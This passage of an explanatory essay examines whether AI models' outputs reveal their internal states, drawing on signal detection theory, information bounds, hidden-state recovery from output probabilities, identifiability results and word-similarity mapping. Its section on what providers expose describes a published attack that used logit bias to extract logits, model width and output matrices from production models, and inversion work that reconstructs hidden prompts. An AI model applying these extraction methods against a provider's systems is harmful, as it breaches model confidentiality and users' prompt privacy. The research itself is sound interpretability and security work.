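If the system's criterion stays at 0 but both bell curves move down by 1, false claims centre on −1 and true claims on 0. Half the true claims and 16% of the false ones then produce evidence above 0. These are the same rates as when the criterion rose to 1 and the curves stayed where they were.

More data cannot separate these two cases, because the rates depend only on the distance from each centre to the criterion. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* likewise argues that in human vision, a shifted criterion and shifted internal responses are equally good explanations without a direct measure of the internal state. The two cases are an example of Anderson's construction in which the translation f subtracts 1 from the evidence and the decision process adjusts for it. In an AI system, the shifted curves could mean that a conversation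 has made every health claim seem less credible, while the shifted criterion could mean that the conversation has made the system more reluctant to say "true".

Researchers have often treated a change in c with no change in d′ as proof that perception stayed the same. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) argue in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that this inference is unsafe, because a real change in perception can appear in the measured bias. Supporting one reading over the other takes further evidence. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination is Related to Asymmetric Interhemispheric Alpha Traveling Waves* interprets a shift in c as a bias in how people represented motion, based on a matching asymmetry in recordings of brain waves.

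A changed readout can also be mistaken for a changed state, because it can alter d′. Suppose the evidence stays the same but the criterion varies at random from one claim to the next, with a standard deviation of 1. The answer depends on x − k, which now has a standard deviation of √2, so the measured sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.71. *Decision noise* (2008) attributes several apparent failures of signal detection theory to unsteady criteria, which it says can also hide real shifts in the criterion. Raising a language model's temperature has a similar effect, and an observer of the text could mistake the extra randomness for lost knowledge.

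Internal measurements can also mislead if the researcher sorts them by the answer given. For the true claims in the table, moving the criterion from 0 to 1 raises the average evidence behind a "true" answer from 1.29 to 1.80, because the system now answers "false" to the weaker cases. The average behind "false" answers also rises, from −0.53 to 0.20. Yet the evidence for the full set of claims has the same distribution in both conditions. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* describes this effect for brain recordings. Someone who compares a model's activations on its "yes" answers before and after a conversation could make the same error, and can avoid it by comparing activations on all the claims.

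### How much a control variable must carry

Signal detection theory assumes that the state is one number and the readout is a threshold. Kim drops both assumptions and considers any state S, context C and output O that each have a finite set of possible values. His example is a memory test in which people say whether an item is old or new, and the payoffs encourage them to say "old" either freely or cautiously. S is the strength of the memory, C is the payoff scheme and O is the answer.

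A model of this task can place the effect of the payoffs in several ways:

- **In the state.** A richer state carries both the strength of the memory and whatever the person needs to know about the payoffs.
- **In the response rule.** The state stays the same and the rule that produces the answer depends directly on the payoffs.
- **In a control variable M.** The state and the rule both stay the same, and the payoffs act only by setting M, which might be a criterion. Once S and M are known, the payoffs make no further difference: p(o | s, m, c) = p(o | s, m).

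Kim does not argue that any of these is correct. He proves a limit on models with a control variable, stated in bits. The entropy H of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, and is one bit for a fair coin toss. The quantity

I(C; O | S) = H(O | S) − H(O | C, S)

is the amount by which learning the context reduces uncertainty about the output when the state is already known. It is zero if the readout ignores the context. The theorem is

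I(C; O | S) ≤ I(C; M | S) ≤ H(M | S).

If context still affects the output once the state is fixed, the control variable must carry at least as much information about the context as the output does with the state fixed, so its entropy must be at least that large.

The proof works out in two ways how much M and O together reveal about C, given S. Counting M first gives I(C; M | S) + I(C; O | M, S), and the last term is zero because context affects the output only through M. Counting O first gives I(C; O | S) + I(C; M | O, S). The two totals are equal, so

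I(C; M | S) = I(C; O | S) + I(C; M | O, S).

The left-hand inequality holds because information is never negative, and the right-hand one holds because the information M carries about the context cannot exceed M's entropy.

In Kim's numerical example, a person at one strength of memory says "old" with probability .8 under one payoff scheme and .2 under the other, and the two schemes are equally common. If the scheme is unknown, "old" has probability .5, so the uncertainty about the response is 1 bit. Knowing the scheme reduces this to 0.722 bits. The control variable must therefore carry at least 0.278 bits of information about the payoffs.

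The entropy of M cannot be as low as 0.278 bits in this case. An entropy that low would require the context to fix the value of M completely. M would also have to differ between the schemes, because the same memory with the same M would give the same answer probabilities. But a variable that always differs between two equally likely schemes has an entropy of one bit. The other 0.722 bits are the uncertainty about the scheme that remains after someone hears the answer, since an "old" answer comes from the cautious scheme one time in five.

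The left-hand inequality can hold with equality. Suppose the person decides at random in advance whether to say "old", with probability .8 or .2 depending on the scheme, and M records that decision. M then carries exactly 0.278 bits about the scheme, although its entropy is one bit. The bound therefore sets the minimum information about the context that must pass through M, but gives little idea of how the mechanism works.

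### The need for a candidate state

An observer has to decide what S is before calculating I(C; O | S). Kim's .8 and .2 are probabilities at a fixed strength of memory. An observer who sees only that people say "old" 80% of the time under one payoff scheme and 20% under the other knows p(o | c), which isn't conditioned on the state. If S is the strength of the memory and doesn't vary, I(C; O | S) is 0.278 bits. If the payoffs changed the state itself and S includes that change, I(C; O | S) is zero, because learning the scheme adds no information about the response once S is known.

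A readout can also reverse completely between contexts without changing how often the system gives each answer. Suppose a system represents half of a set of claims as true and half as false. In one context it reports what it represents, and in the other it reports the opposite. It says "true" half the time in both. But given the state behind an answer, the context determines the answer, so I(C; O | S) is one bit. An observer could detect the reversal by comparing answers to individual claims across contexts, but would still not know whether the system had reversed its reports or changed its view of every claim.

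Kim acknowledges that behaviour alone does not show where a system represents the context, and that choosing between the accounts requires further assumptions, manipulations or measurements of the process. The most direct manipulation is to hold the state fixed and change only the context.

### Crossing states with contexts

In ordinary use, a system reads the state that a conversation produced under the conditions of that same conversation. State and readout always change together, which is why their effects are impossible to separate. An experimenter with access to the internals can break this link by taking the state from one conversation and reading it under the conditions of another. For the knuckle question, the predictions are:

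| State taken from | Readout conditions taken from | "Yes" if only the state changed | "Yes" if only the readout changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | Fresh conversation | 20% | 20% |
| Aunt conversation | Aunt conversation | 80% | 80% |
| Aunt conversation | Fresh conversation | 80% | 20% |
| Fresh conversation | Aunt conversation | 20% | 80% |

A passive observer sees only the rows where both columns have the same conversation, and the two accounts predict the same results there. Their predictions differ in the mixed rows, which may show intermediate values if both the state and the readout changed. The mixed rows can also reveal two changes that cancel out. For example, a model might reverse both how it encodes a claim and how it reads the code, leaving its answers unchanged. A mixed row would reveal this because reading the old code with the new rule would give the wrong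 answer.

In *Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task* (2026), Kim applied this idea to small recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next. Each network moved through a 9 × 9 maze with two possible goals and saw only the 3 × 3 area around it. The context determined which goal was the target and switched once per run. In one version the target changed from the first goal to the second at step 25, and in another from the second to the first at step 30. Reaching the new target counted as success only if the network had already reached the old one.

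Kim compared three designs. A labelled network received the context as part of its input at every step. A memory network received no context but had extra numbers in its state. It could presumably learn when to change goals because the switch always came at the same step. In an intervention network, the recurrent part received no context either, and produced a state z. A matrix W that depended on the context then adjusted the state just before the network chose its move:

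z′ = z + 0.1 W z.

The labelled network solved both phases in all ten training runs of each version. The intervention network did so in nine runs of the step-25 version and seven of the step-30 version. The best memory network, with 16 extra numbers, solved both phases in ten runs of the step-25 version and nine of the step-30 version. Larger memories did no better.

The intervention network is the clearest case for the crossed test because context enters only after z has formed. Kim stored many values of z, applied each context's matrix to every one, and compared the resulting probabilities that the next move would reach the current target. For each z, he averaged the two sets of probabilities and measured how far each set lay from that average. He then took the mean over all the stored states. For a single state with a probability of .8 in one context and .2 in the other, this gives the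 same 0.278 bits as before.

The intervention network scored 0.034 bits in the step-25 version and 0.046 in the step-30 version, out of a maximum of one bit. Kim suggests that the values are small because in most positions the network is just navigating, and either context leads to the same move. If the context contributed 0.278 bits in one state out of eight and nothing in the others, the average would be 0.035.

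The memory network's scores make these results harder to interpret. It receives no context, so swapping the context while its state stays fixed cannot change its moves, yet it scored 0.024 and 0.042 bits. This is probably because the outcome was defined as "reaching the current target". The target depends on the context, so the same move can count as a success in one context and a failure in the other. The intervention network's score probably includes some of this effect, and it exceeded the memory network's by no more than chance could explain. An outcome defined without reference to the context, such as which square the network enters next, would have been a cleaner test. Kim examined single moves but found them less informative and left them out.

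Crossing also requires choosing what to hold fixed. If the experimenter copies all of a language model's keys and values, the copy includes those for the ten messages, so any effect the messages have counts as a changed state. If the experimenter copies too little, the copy leaves out part of what the model represents about knuckles, and that part counts as readout. The combination may also never arise in normal use, in which case the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

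Crossing also doesn't settle the dispute over pictures and statements. A translation that is the same in every context leaves all four rows of the table unchanged, so the table can't determine the state's format. Only a translation that differs between contexts changes the mixed rows.

An observer with only text can attempt a weaker version. After the ten messages, the observer could ask one copy of the conversation what the medical evidence shows and another copy what the user would like to hear. The history is the same in both, and only the final question differs. If the model answers no to the question about evidence, the messages have not erased what it represents about knuckles. If it answers yes, the observer has learned less, because the model may still be trying to agree and the new question is itself an input that may change the state.

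## What output probabilities reveal about the last layer

A language model turns its final hidden state into probabilities with the same matrix and softmax function in every context. If the probabilities change while the temperature stays fixed, the final hidden state must have changed. An observer who sees enough of the probabilities can even reconstruct that state, although not its coordinates in the model's own basis.

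### From probabilities back to the hidden state

Let h be the final hidden state after the model has rescaled it, and let wᵢ be the vector that the output matrix holds for token i, so that the token's logit is the dot product wᵢ·h. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum in the softmax formula, which depends on every token and which the observer may not know. At temperature 1, the logarithm of the ratio is then the difference between the two logits:

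log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h.

Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for h.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, h = ln 2, and three tokens have output weights 0, 1 and 2. The logits are 0, ln 2 and 2 ln 2, and their exponentials are 1, 2 and 4. These add up to 7, so the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. An observer who knows the weights can divide the second probability by the first and take the logarithm, which gives ln 2. This equals h times the difference between the two weights, which is 1, so h must be ln 2. The third probability gives no further information about h, because its log-ratio to the first is just 2h.

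An observer who doesn't know the weights can't tell how large h is. Doubling the state to 2 ln 2 and halving the weights to 0, ½ and 1 leaves every logit the same. Even the sign of h is unknown, because a state of −ln 2 with weights 0, −1 and −2 also gives the same probabilities. The observer can still compare the states that different prompts produce. If a second prompt leads to probabilities of 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13, the log-ratio of the first two tokens is ln 3, so the second state is about 1.58 times the first whichever weights are correct.

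A real hidden state h has D numbers, so recovering it takes D independent equations. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result. For any D tokens and one further reference token, the D log-ratios of the tokens' probabilities to the reference token's probability form a vector equal to Ah, where A is a D × D matrix whose rows are the token vectors minus the reference vector. If A is invertible, the D + 1 probabilities contain all the information in h. A is the same for every prompt, so the observer recovers every state in the same unknown coordinates. Flat boundaries stay flat in these coordinates but angles can change, so the observer can train a probe on the recovered states but cannot rely on the cosines between them.

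Some tokens have nearly dependent vectors, which can make A almost impossible to invert. Nazir and colleagues avoided this by using D + 100 randomly chosen tokens.

They wanted the hidden states to reconstruct prompts that the observer cannot see. They trained a second network on two million prompts to turn recovered states back into text. Using the state from a single generation step of Llama 2, it reproduced 27.0% of the test prompts exactly. An older method that used the probabilities of the entire vocabulary reproduced 26.6%, which supports the claim that the shorter list loses nothing. Later steps add information, and exact recovery on the chat version rose from 24% with one step to 51% with 64. Probabilities can thus expose much of a hidden prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues found that many hidden tokens led GPT-2 to write identical text.

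The method can mislead an observer if the provider changes the temperature without saying so. Raising it from 1 to 2 halves every log-ratio, so each recovered state comes out half as long even though the actual hidden states are the same. The observer might notice that every log-ratio shrank by the same factor, which a real change of state would rarely cause.

In the knuckle case, a rise in the log-ratio of "yes" to "no" would not show whether the model now represents the claim as true or has only become more prone to agree, because either change could produce the same final state.

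### What providers expose

Recovering hidden states from output probabilities is mainly useful for closed models, because the observer doesn't have their weights. Those models' providers decide how many probabilities to release.

Until 2024, some providers released enough information to reveal part of the model. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a number, called a bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this bias to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the model's first choice, and then subtracted it from those tokens' log-probabilities. They repeated this across the vocabulary to obtain every logit for a prompt, up to a shared constant.

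The logits also reveal the model's width, D, which is the number of values in its hidden state. Each list of logits is a linear combination of the D columns of the output matrix, so no collection of prompts can produce more than D linearly independent lists. Carlini and colleagues counted the independent lists and found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI confirmed. They also recovered ada's output matrix for $4 and babbage's for $12, each up to multiplication by an unknown D × D matrix. For GPT-2-small, they counted 757 independent lists instead of 768, which they attribute to the model effectively using only 757 dimensions.

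They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers are not linear. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack.

Access to log-probabilities now varies by model. OpenAI's chat reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that some models, particularly newer reasoning models, may not support every parameter. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer wrote that log-probabilities had been unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview. But in a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported getting the top 20 log-probabilities from gpt-5.4, while the same request to gpt-5.4-mini failed.

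Google's guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to retrieve the log-probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. The documentation of LangChain, a software library for building on language models, gives a maximum of 20 candidates per step. A user's post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that those two models returned no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Another post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that one of Google's newer interfaces lacks the setting. Both posts describe individual developers' experiences, and providers can change access at any time.

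Twenty probabilities give 19 log-ratios, which leave 4,077 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional hidden state undetermined. The 20 most likely tokens also differ between prompts. Nazir and colleagues estimate that their method would need about 4,600 probabilities per step for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

If the interface still lets users bias logits, they can obtain the missing values one by one. They raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it instead of the original top token, and the bias required equals the gap between the two logits. Each token takes several queries.

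### Directions that barely affect predictions

Some parts of a state are hard to recover even from a full set of probabilities. Suppose the state has two numbers, and the output weights on the second number differ between tokens by at most 0.001. Increasing that number by 1 then changes each log-ratio by at most 0.001. The matrix A may still be invertible, but an observer whose log-ratios are accurate to two decimal places would learn almost nothing about the second number.

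In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) found something similar in the middle layers of language models. Bell measured how strongly a model's prediction error responds to small changes in the hidden state, and picked the 128 directions with the strongest response. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, these directions accounted for more than 99% of the total response. Small changes in any of the thousands of other directions should therefore have little effect on the next token.

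The differences between prompts are spread much more evenly. Bell measured the distance from each prompt's state to the nearest state of another prompt, first in full and then along only the 128 directions. Across ten models, the second distance was close to √(128/D) times the first, where D is the model's width, or 18% at a width of 4,096. This is about what 128 random directions would give. Most of the difference between a prompt and its nearest neighbour therefore lies in directions that have relatively little effect on the next prediction.

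The 99% figure probably overstates how concentrated the effect is. For the larger models, Bell used only 200 text samples, whose responses can span no more than 200 directions, so the top 128 would account for at least 64% of the total even if the responses had no pattern. Bell also found that the 128 directions were not stable from one half of the samples to the other.

When Bell deleted the 128 sensitive directions from the state and ran the remaining layers, Mistral-7B's next-token probabilities shifted by only 0.06 nats. Deleting all the other directions instead shifted the predictions of the three larger models by between five and ten nats. The less sensitive directions therefore matter collectively, even though a small change in any one of them does little. In GPT-2 models, deleting the sensitive directions did more damage than deleting the others.

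Bell tested only the next token. Information that barely affects that token can still influence later ones through the stored keys and values. This may be why Nazir and colleagues recovered more of each prompt when they included later steps.

A designer can also hide part of the final state completely. Bell trained small models whose output matrix uses only 128 of the 768 numbers in the final state. The other 640 have no effect on the probabilities, so no set of log-ratios can reveal them. These models predicted text worse than an ordinary model of the same size, with an average error of 5.80 nats per token instead of 4.23.

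### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose a developer trains one model to imitate another, and the two give the same probabilities for every text. Their final hidden states can still differ by an invertible matrix, because a change to the token vectors can cancel its effect. Roeder, Metz and Kingma prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that, under one condition, this is the only way the final hidden states can differ.

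Let h(x) be the first model's final state after text x, and let h′(x) be the second's, with D numbers in each. Equal probabilities mean equal log-ratios, so for any two tokens

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h(x) = (w′ᵢ − w′ⱼ)·h′(x).

Take D pairs of tokens, and make the differences between their vectors the rows of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then L h(x) = L′ h′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

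h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x).

The matrix L⁻¹L′ does not depend on x, so a single linear map turns every final state of the second model into the corresponding state of the first. This property is called linear identifiability.

The diversity condition requires L and L′ to be invertible. This means the differences between token vectors must point in D independent directions, which takes at least D + 1 tokens. GPT-2-small has more than enough, with 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers in its last hidden state. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 numbers in its last hidden state fails the condition.

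Having enough tokens does not guarantee diversity. Suppose the state has two numbers and the three tokens have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). These vectors differ only in the first coordinate, so the second number never affects the output probabilities. Two models could therefore produce identical probabilities even if one stored the user's opinion about knuckles in the second number and the other stored noise there.

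Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks follow the theorem by training two small language models on the same text. Each model's final state had only two numbers. The two sets of states looked different but nearly coincided after a linear map. In further experiments, networks followed the theorem more closely with more data, greater capacity and longer training.

### Nearly the same outputs

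In practice, two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. The most common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where p and q are the probabilities from the two models. It is zero when they are identical. The 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though their final hidden states are far from being linear transformations of each other.

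KL divergence gives very little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose two models both give token A almost all the probability. The first gives B a probability of one in 10,000 and C one in 100 million, and the second swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence is about 0.0009 nats, so an observer would need more than a thousand sampled tokens to gain one nat of evidence about which model wrote the text. But the log-ratio of B to A is −9.2 in the first model and −18.4 in the second, and the values for C are reversed. Because an observer reconstructs the hidden state from log-ratios, rare tokens count as much as common ones.

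Nielsen and colleagues' proof uses a similar swap. In their first model, all the token vectors have the same length, and the hidden states cluster around them. The second model rearranges the token vectors and moves each cluster along with its token. Each hidden state still gives the same token the highest probability, but its cluster has different neighbours. Lengthening the token vectors raises the probability both models give that token, which lowers the KL divergence between the models without moving the hidden states.

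Nielsen and colleagues used the mean canonical correlation to measure how closely two models' states are linearly related. The method finds the pair of directions, one in each model's states, along which positions correlate most strongly, and then repeats this for the remaining directions. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two sets of states, and close to 0 if they have no linear relationship. As the researchers increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

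They also found a rearrangement of this kind in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one classifier, and between those for automobiles and horses in the other. The two had almost the same test error, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This shows that models with similar performance can have different hidden states. Their outputs were not nearly identical, though, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats.

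Such differences may be less common in large networks. On a simple task with artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks ended up with more similar hidden states.

### Comparing logits instead

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace KL with a measure that gives unlikely outputs the same weight as likely ones. They first subtract the average logit from each model's logits, which removes the constant that softmax ignores. If u(x) and u′(x) are the resulting lists, the squared logit distance is

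d² = average over x of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences, averaged over inputs. In the example with tokens A, B and C, the KL divergence is 0.0009 but the logit distance is about 13.

They prove that a small logit distance guarantees similar hidden states:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Dμ).

Here μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the D directions in which they vary. For example, if D is 50, μ is 2 and d² is 10, the correlation must be at least 0.9. If the logits hardly vary along one of these directions, μ is close to zero and the guarantee is weak.

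A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no output is too unlikely. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, with τ below one third, then

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)²/τ) × KL.

With GPT-2's vocabulary, τ cannot exceed 1/50,257, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 24 million. Real models assign many tokens far lower probabilities, so the factor is even larger in practice. A KL divergence that looks tiny therefore guarantees almost nothing about hidden states.

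Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They trained one group of students to minimise KL and two others to match the teacher's logits, one using absolute differences and the other squared differences. The first dataset was artificial, with seven labels, and each final state had two numbers. The second was CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes. The third, SUB, has generated bird images in 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. For SUB, they trained the teacher so that a linear classifier could read both the class and the attribute from its final state.

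| Data | What the student minimised | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL | .999 | .580 | – |
| Artificial | Absolute logit differences | .999 | .999 | – |
| Artificial | Squared logit differences | .999 | .999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | .480 | .515 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit differences | .492 | .767 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit differences | .493 | .763 | – |
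| SUB birds | KL | .93 | .42 | .06 |
| SUB birds | Absolute logit differences | .92 | .99 | .75 |
| SUB birds | Squared logit differences | .92 | .99 | .72 |

The students' accuracy on the artificial data doesn't reveal that their hidden states differ. On the bird data, the KL students named the species slightly more accurately than the other students, but a linear classifier could barely recover the birds' attributes from their hidden states. Its accuracy was .06, compared with .03 for guessing and .92 for the teacher. The logit-trained students kept most of the attribute information, so the teacher's logits must have contained it, probably in the scores for the incorrect species.

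Nielsen and colleagues also prove that if a linear classifier can read a property from the teacher's states, the error of the best linear classifier for that property on the student's states is at most a constant times the squared logit distance.

The mean canonical correlation doesn't test whether the linear maps for the hidden states and the token vectors are compatible, which linear identifiability requires. It can equal 1 for both even if the maps are unrelated, in which case the models' outputs differ. Nielsen and colleagues therefore also measured how much the hidden states differ after applying the map that the token vectors imply, L⁻¹L′. On the artificial data, this mismatch was 49.5 for the KL students and 0.20 for those trained on squared logit differences. On the bird data, it was 3,100 and 1.6, respectively.

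But the experiments don't entirely isolate the effect of ignoring unlikely outputs. On the artificial data and the birds, the students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the KL students trained less successfully. The models were also small image classifiers and toy classifiers, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They add that a teacher's scores for unlikely labels may be mostly noise, which a student trained on logits would copy.

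The limit of 20 probabilities matters to an observer of a closed model because it leaves out the unlikely tokens, where two models with similar outputs can differ most. If a provider replaces a model with one whose top 20 probabilities are nearly the same, the observer cannot conclude that the two models' final hidden states are related by a linear map.

### Earlier layers

Linear identifiability applies only to the final hidden state. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show how much freedom an earlier layer can have, even in a simple network. Their network computes a hidden state h = W₁x from an input x and then an output y = W₂h, with no other operations.

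Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the task is to output x₁. One network has the hidden state (x₁, 0) and another has (x₁, 10x₂). Both output the first hidden number, so they agree on every input. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first network's hidden states are identical, with a cosine similarity of 1, while the second network's are (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a similarity of −0.98. No invertible linear map connects the two networks' hidden states, because the first network discards x₂.

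Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that solves a given task in such a network. If nothing limits the size of the weights, the hidden states can take almost any arrangement. In one example, the task was to place items in a hierarchy, and they chose weights that gave correct outputs while arranging the items' hidden states in the outline of an elephant.

The hidden representations can vary much less if the network solves the task with the smallest possible hidden states and output weights. The training data then determine their geometry, apart from rotations and reflections. The same is true if the network minimises the total size of both weight matrices, although the resulting geometry is generally different. So two networks that compute the same function may represent its inputs differently, even if each is minimal in one of these ways.

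Conversely, two networks can share the same hidden states but compute different functions, because their output weights differ. In simulations, Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which type of solution each network used, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

They then looked for pressures that might push a network towards the economical solutions. Noise in the weights favoured these solutions, because the error it causes grows with the size of the hidden states and output weights. In the example with x₁ and x₂, an error of ε in the output weight on the second hidden number changes the second network's output by 10εx₂ but does not change the first network's output. Performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs did not favour the economical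 solutions.

In networks with a simple nonlinearity, hidden states can also vary without changing the predicted labels. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden states of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every training image. Before the weights were altered, the hidden states had reflected the digit classes, which Braun and colleagues attribute to starting training from small weights. Inferring the geometry of an earlier layer from outputs therefore requires some knowledge of how the model was trained, such as whether training penalised large weights.

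## Recovering a model's map of word meanings from its choices

Braun and colleagues' elephant examples show that a network's outputs need not determine how an earlier layer arranges its inputs. In trained language models, though, the outputs may still reflect that arrangement. Researchers can test this in open models by building a map of word meanings from a model's text alone, as psychologists do with people, and comparing it with the map formed by the model's hidden states.

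### From choices to a map

The method starts with a table of counts. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses which words go best with "knuckle", "joint" and "violin", and makes these choices:

| Cue | "bone" | "finger" | "music" |
|---|---|---|---|
| knuckle | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| joint | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| violin | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a list of numbers, so the observer can compare two rows by their cosine, just as with hidden states. Every row here has Euclidean length 5. For "knuckle" and "joint", the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. The cosine is 0.48 for "knuckle" and "violin", which both go with "finger", and 0.36 for "joint" and "violin". Two words with similar rows count as close in meaning even if the model never chose one for the other.

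Suppose the cosines between the model's hidden states for the same pairs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, correlates the two lists of cosines. The correlation here is .76. "Knuckle" and "joint" are closest together in both maps, but the maps differ in which of the two is nearer to "violin".

The analysis compares only similarities, so it doesn't matter that a row has three numbers and a hidden state has thousands. Three pairs are too few to establish anything, but a list of 5,000 words gives about 12.5 million pairs.

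### Forced choice and free association

Schiekiera and colleagues applied this method to eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns. They ran more than 17.5 million trials of two tasks.

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue and 16 other nouns, and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. The researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them into 313 sets, so each noun appeared with each cue exactly once. In the free-association task, the model wrote five words that the cue brought to mind, and repeated this 126 times per cue. Both tasks produced about 630 responses per cue. The researchers reweighted the counts so that words chosen for many different cues mattered less.

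The researchers compared the resulting maps with each model's hidden states at every layer. They also tried three maps that didn't use the model's behaviour. One came from FastText, a set of word vectors learned from web text, and another from BERT, an older language model. The third, which they call the consensus, averaged the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models.

| Source of the map | Mean correlation with hidden states | Overlap in each word's five nearest neighbours |
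|---|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | .74 | .51 |
| Forced choice | .43 | .20 |
| FastText | .20 | .15 |
| Free association | .18 | .18 |
| BERT | .11 | .16 |

Free association did worse because different cues rarely share responses. The roughly 630 responses to a cue contained only about 22 different words, while a typical model used about 18,600 different words across all the cues. Two cues that aren't closely related will often have no responses in common, so their cosine is zero whether they are slightly related or unrelated.

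Forced choice makes the model consider every noun on the list. Each row has about 610 chosen nouns out of 4,999, so two rows filled at random would share about 74. Rows for related cues share more, and even a modest difference can be detectable in the cosine similarity between them.

The overlap in nearest neighbours supports this explanation. Free association is almost as good as forced choice at finding a word's five nearest neighbours. It is weaker at ordering the thousands of more distant words, which make up most of the pairs in the correlation.

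### The layer that matches best

A word's hidden state depends on the text before it, so Schiekiera and colleagues had to decide what that text should be. They extracted hidden states in four ways:

- from 50 ordinary sentences containing the word, averaging the results
- from a question asking what the word means
- from the forced-choice instructions, without the candidate words
- from the free-association instructions

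Hidden states extracted from ordinary sentences had a mean correlation of .35 with the forced-choice map. The mean correlation was .43 with the question about meaning and .46 with both sets of instructions. The match therefore doesn't require extracting the hidden states with the same instructions that produced the choices.

The surrounding text also affected which layer matched best. With the question or the instructions, the best match came on average about 30% of the way through the network, compared with about 72% with ordinary sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, these depths are roughly layers 10 and 23.

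Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over sentences mixes a word's different senses and topics. In the question and the instructions, every word follows the same text, so any difference between two hidden states must come from the words themselves. With ordinary sentences, the difference also depends on what each word's 50 sentences were about. This could explain the weaker match, but it doesn't explain why the best layer is so much later. An observer who says that a model's choices reflect its early layers would therefore also have to specify the context in which the words appeared.

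### How much the choices add

The other models' hidden states predicted a model's hidden states much better than its own choices did. The consensus by itself accounts for roughly 55% of the variation and forced choice by itself for roughly 18%, calculated by squaring each correlation. The choices might therefore mainly reveal what all these models have in common.

To test this, Schiekiera and colleagues used a regression to predict how similar two words' hidden states are. They fitted it to pairs drawn from 80% of the words and tested it on pairs drawn from the other 20%. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, R² (the share of variation explained) was .569. Adding forced choice raised R² by .022 on average, and adding free association raised it by .002. With both added, R² was .587, a total gain of .018, which is slightly less than the .022 reported for forced choice alone.

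Gains vary widely around the average. For Gemma-2-9B with ordinary sentences, adding behaviour raised R² by .159. The result also depends on how researchers process the hidden states. A language model's hidden states tend to point in similar directions, so Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state before calculating cosines. Without this step, the mean gain from forced choice fell to .004, although it was still positive for all eight models.

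Forced choices differ enough between models to identify which one made them. Given one word's similarities to 1,000 others, a classifier identified the right model out of eight 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. But the small gain in the regression suggests that most of these differences don't help predict the hidden states. Some may come from the readout, for example if one model tends to pick words near the start of a list.

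The evidence is also correlational. Schiekiera and colleagues note that even a strong match would not show that the hidden states they measured cause the choices. They propose altering specific activations and checking whether the choices change as predicted.

They also suggest using forced choice on closed models. An observer could then say how a closed model groups these nouns under these instructions, and might notice if the provider replaced it with another model. If the closed model resembles the eight small models in the study, the observer could also guess that its internal similarities loosely follow the map, but that guess would be unreliable for any particular pair of words. The average of several open models' hidden states would probably be a better guide, and it requires no queries to the closed model.

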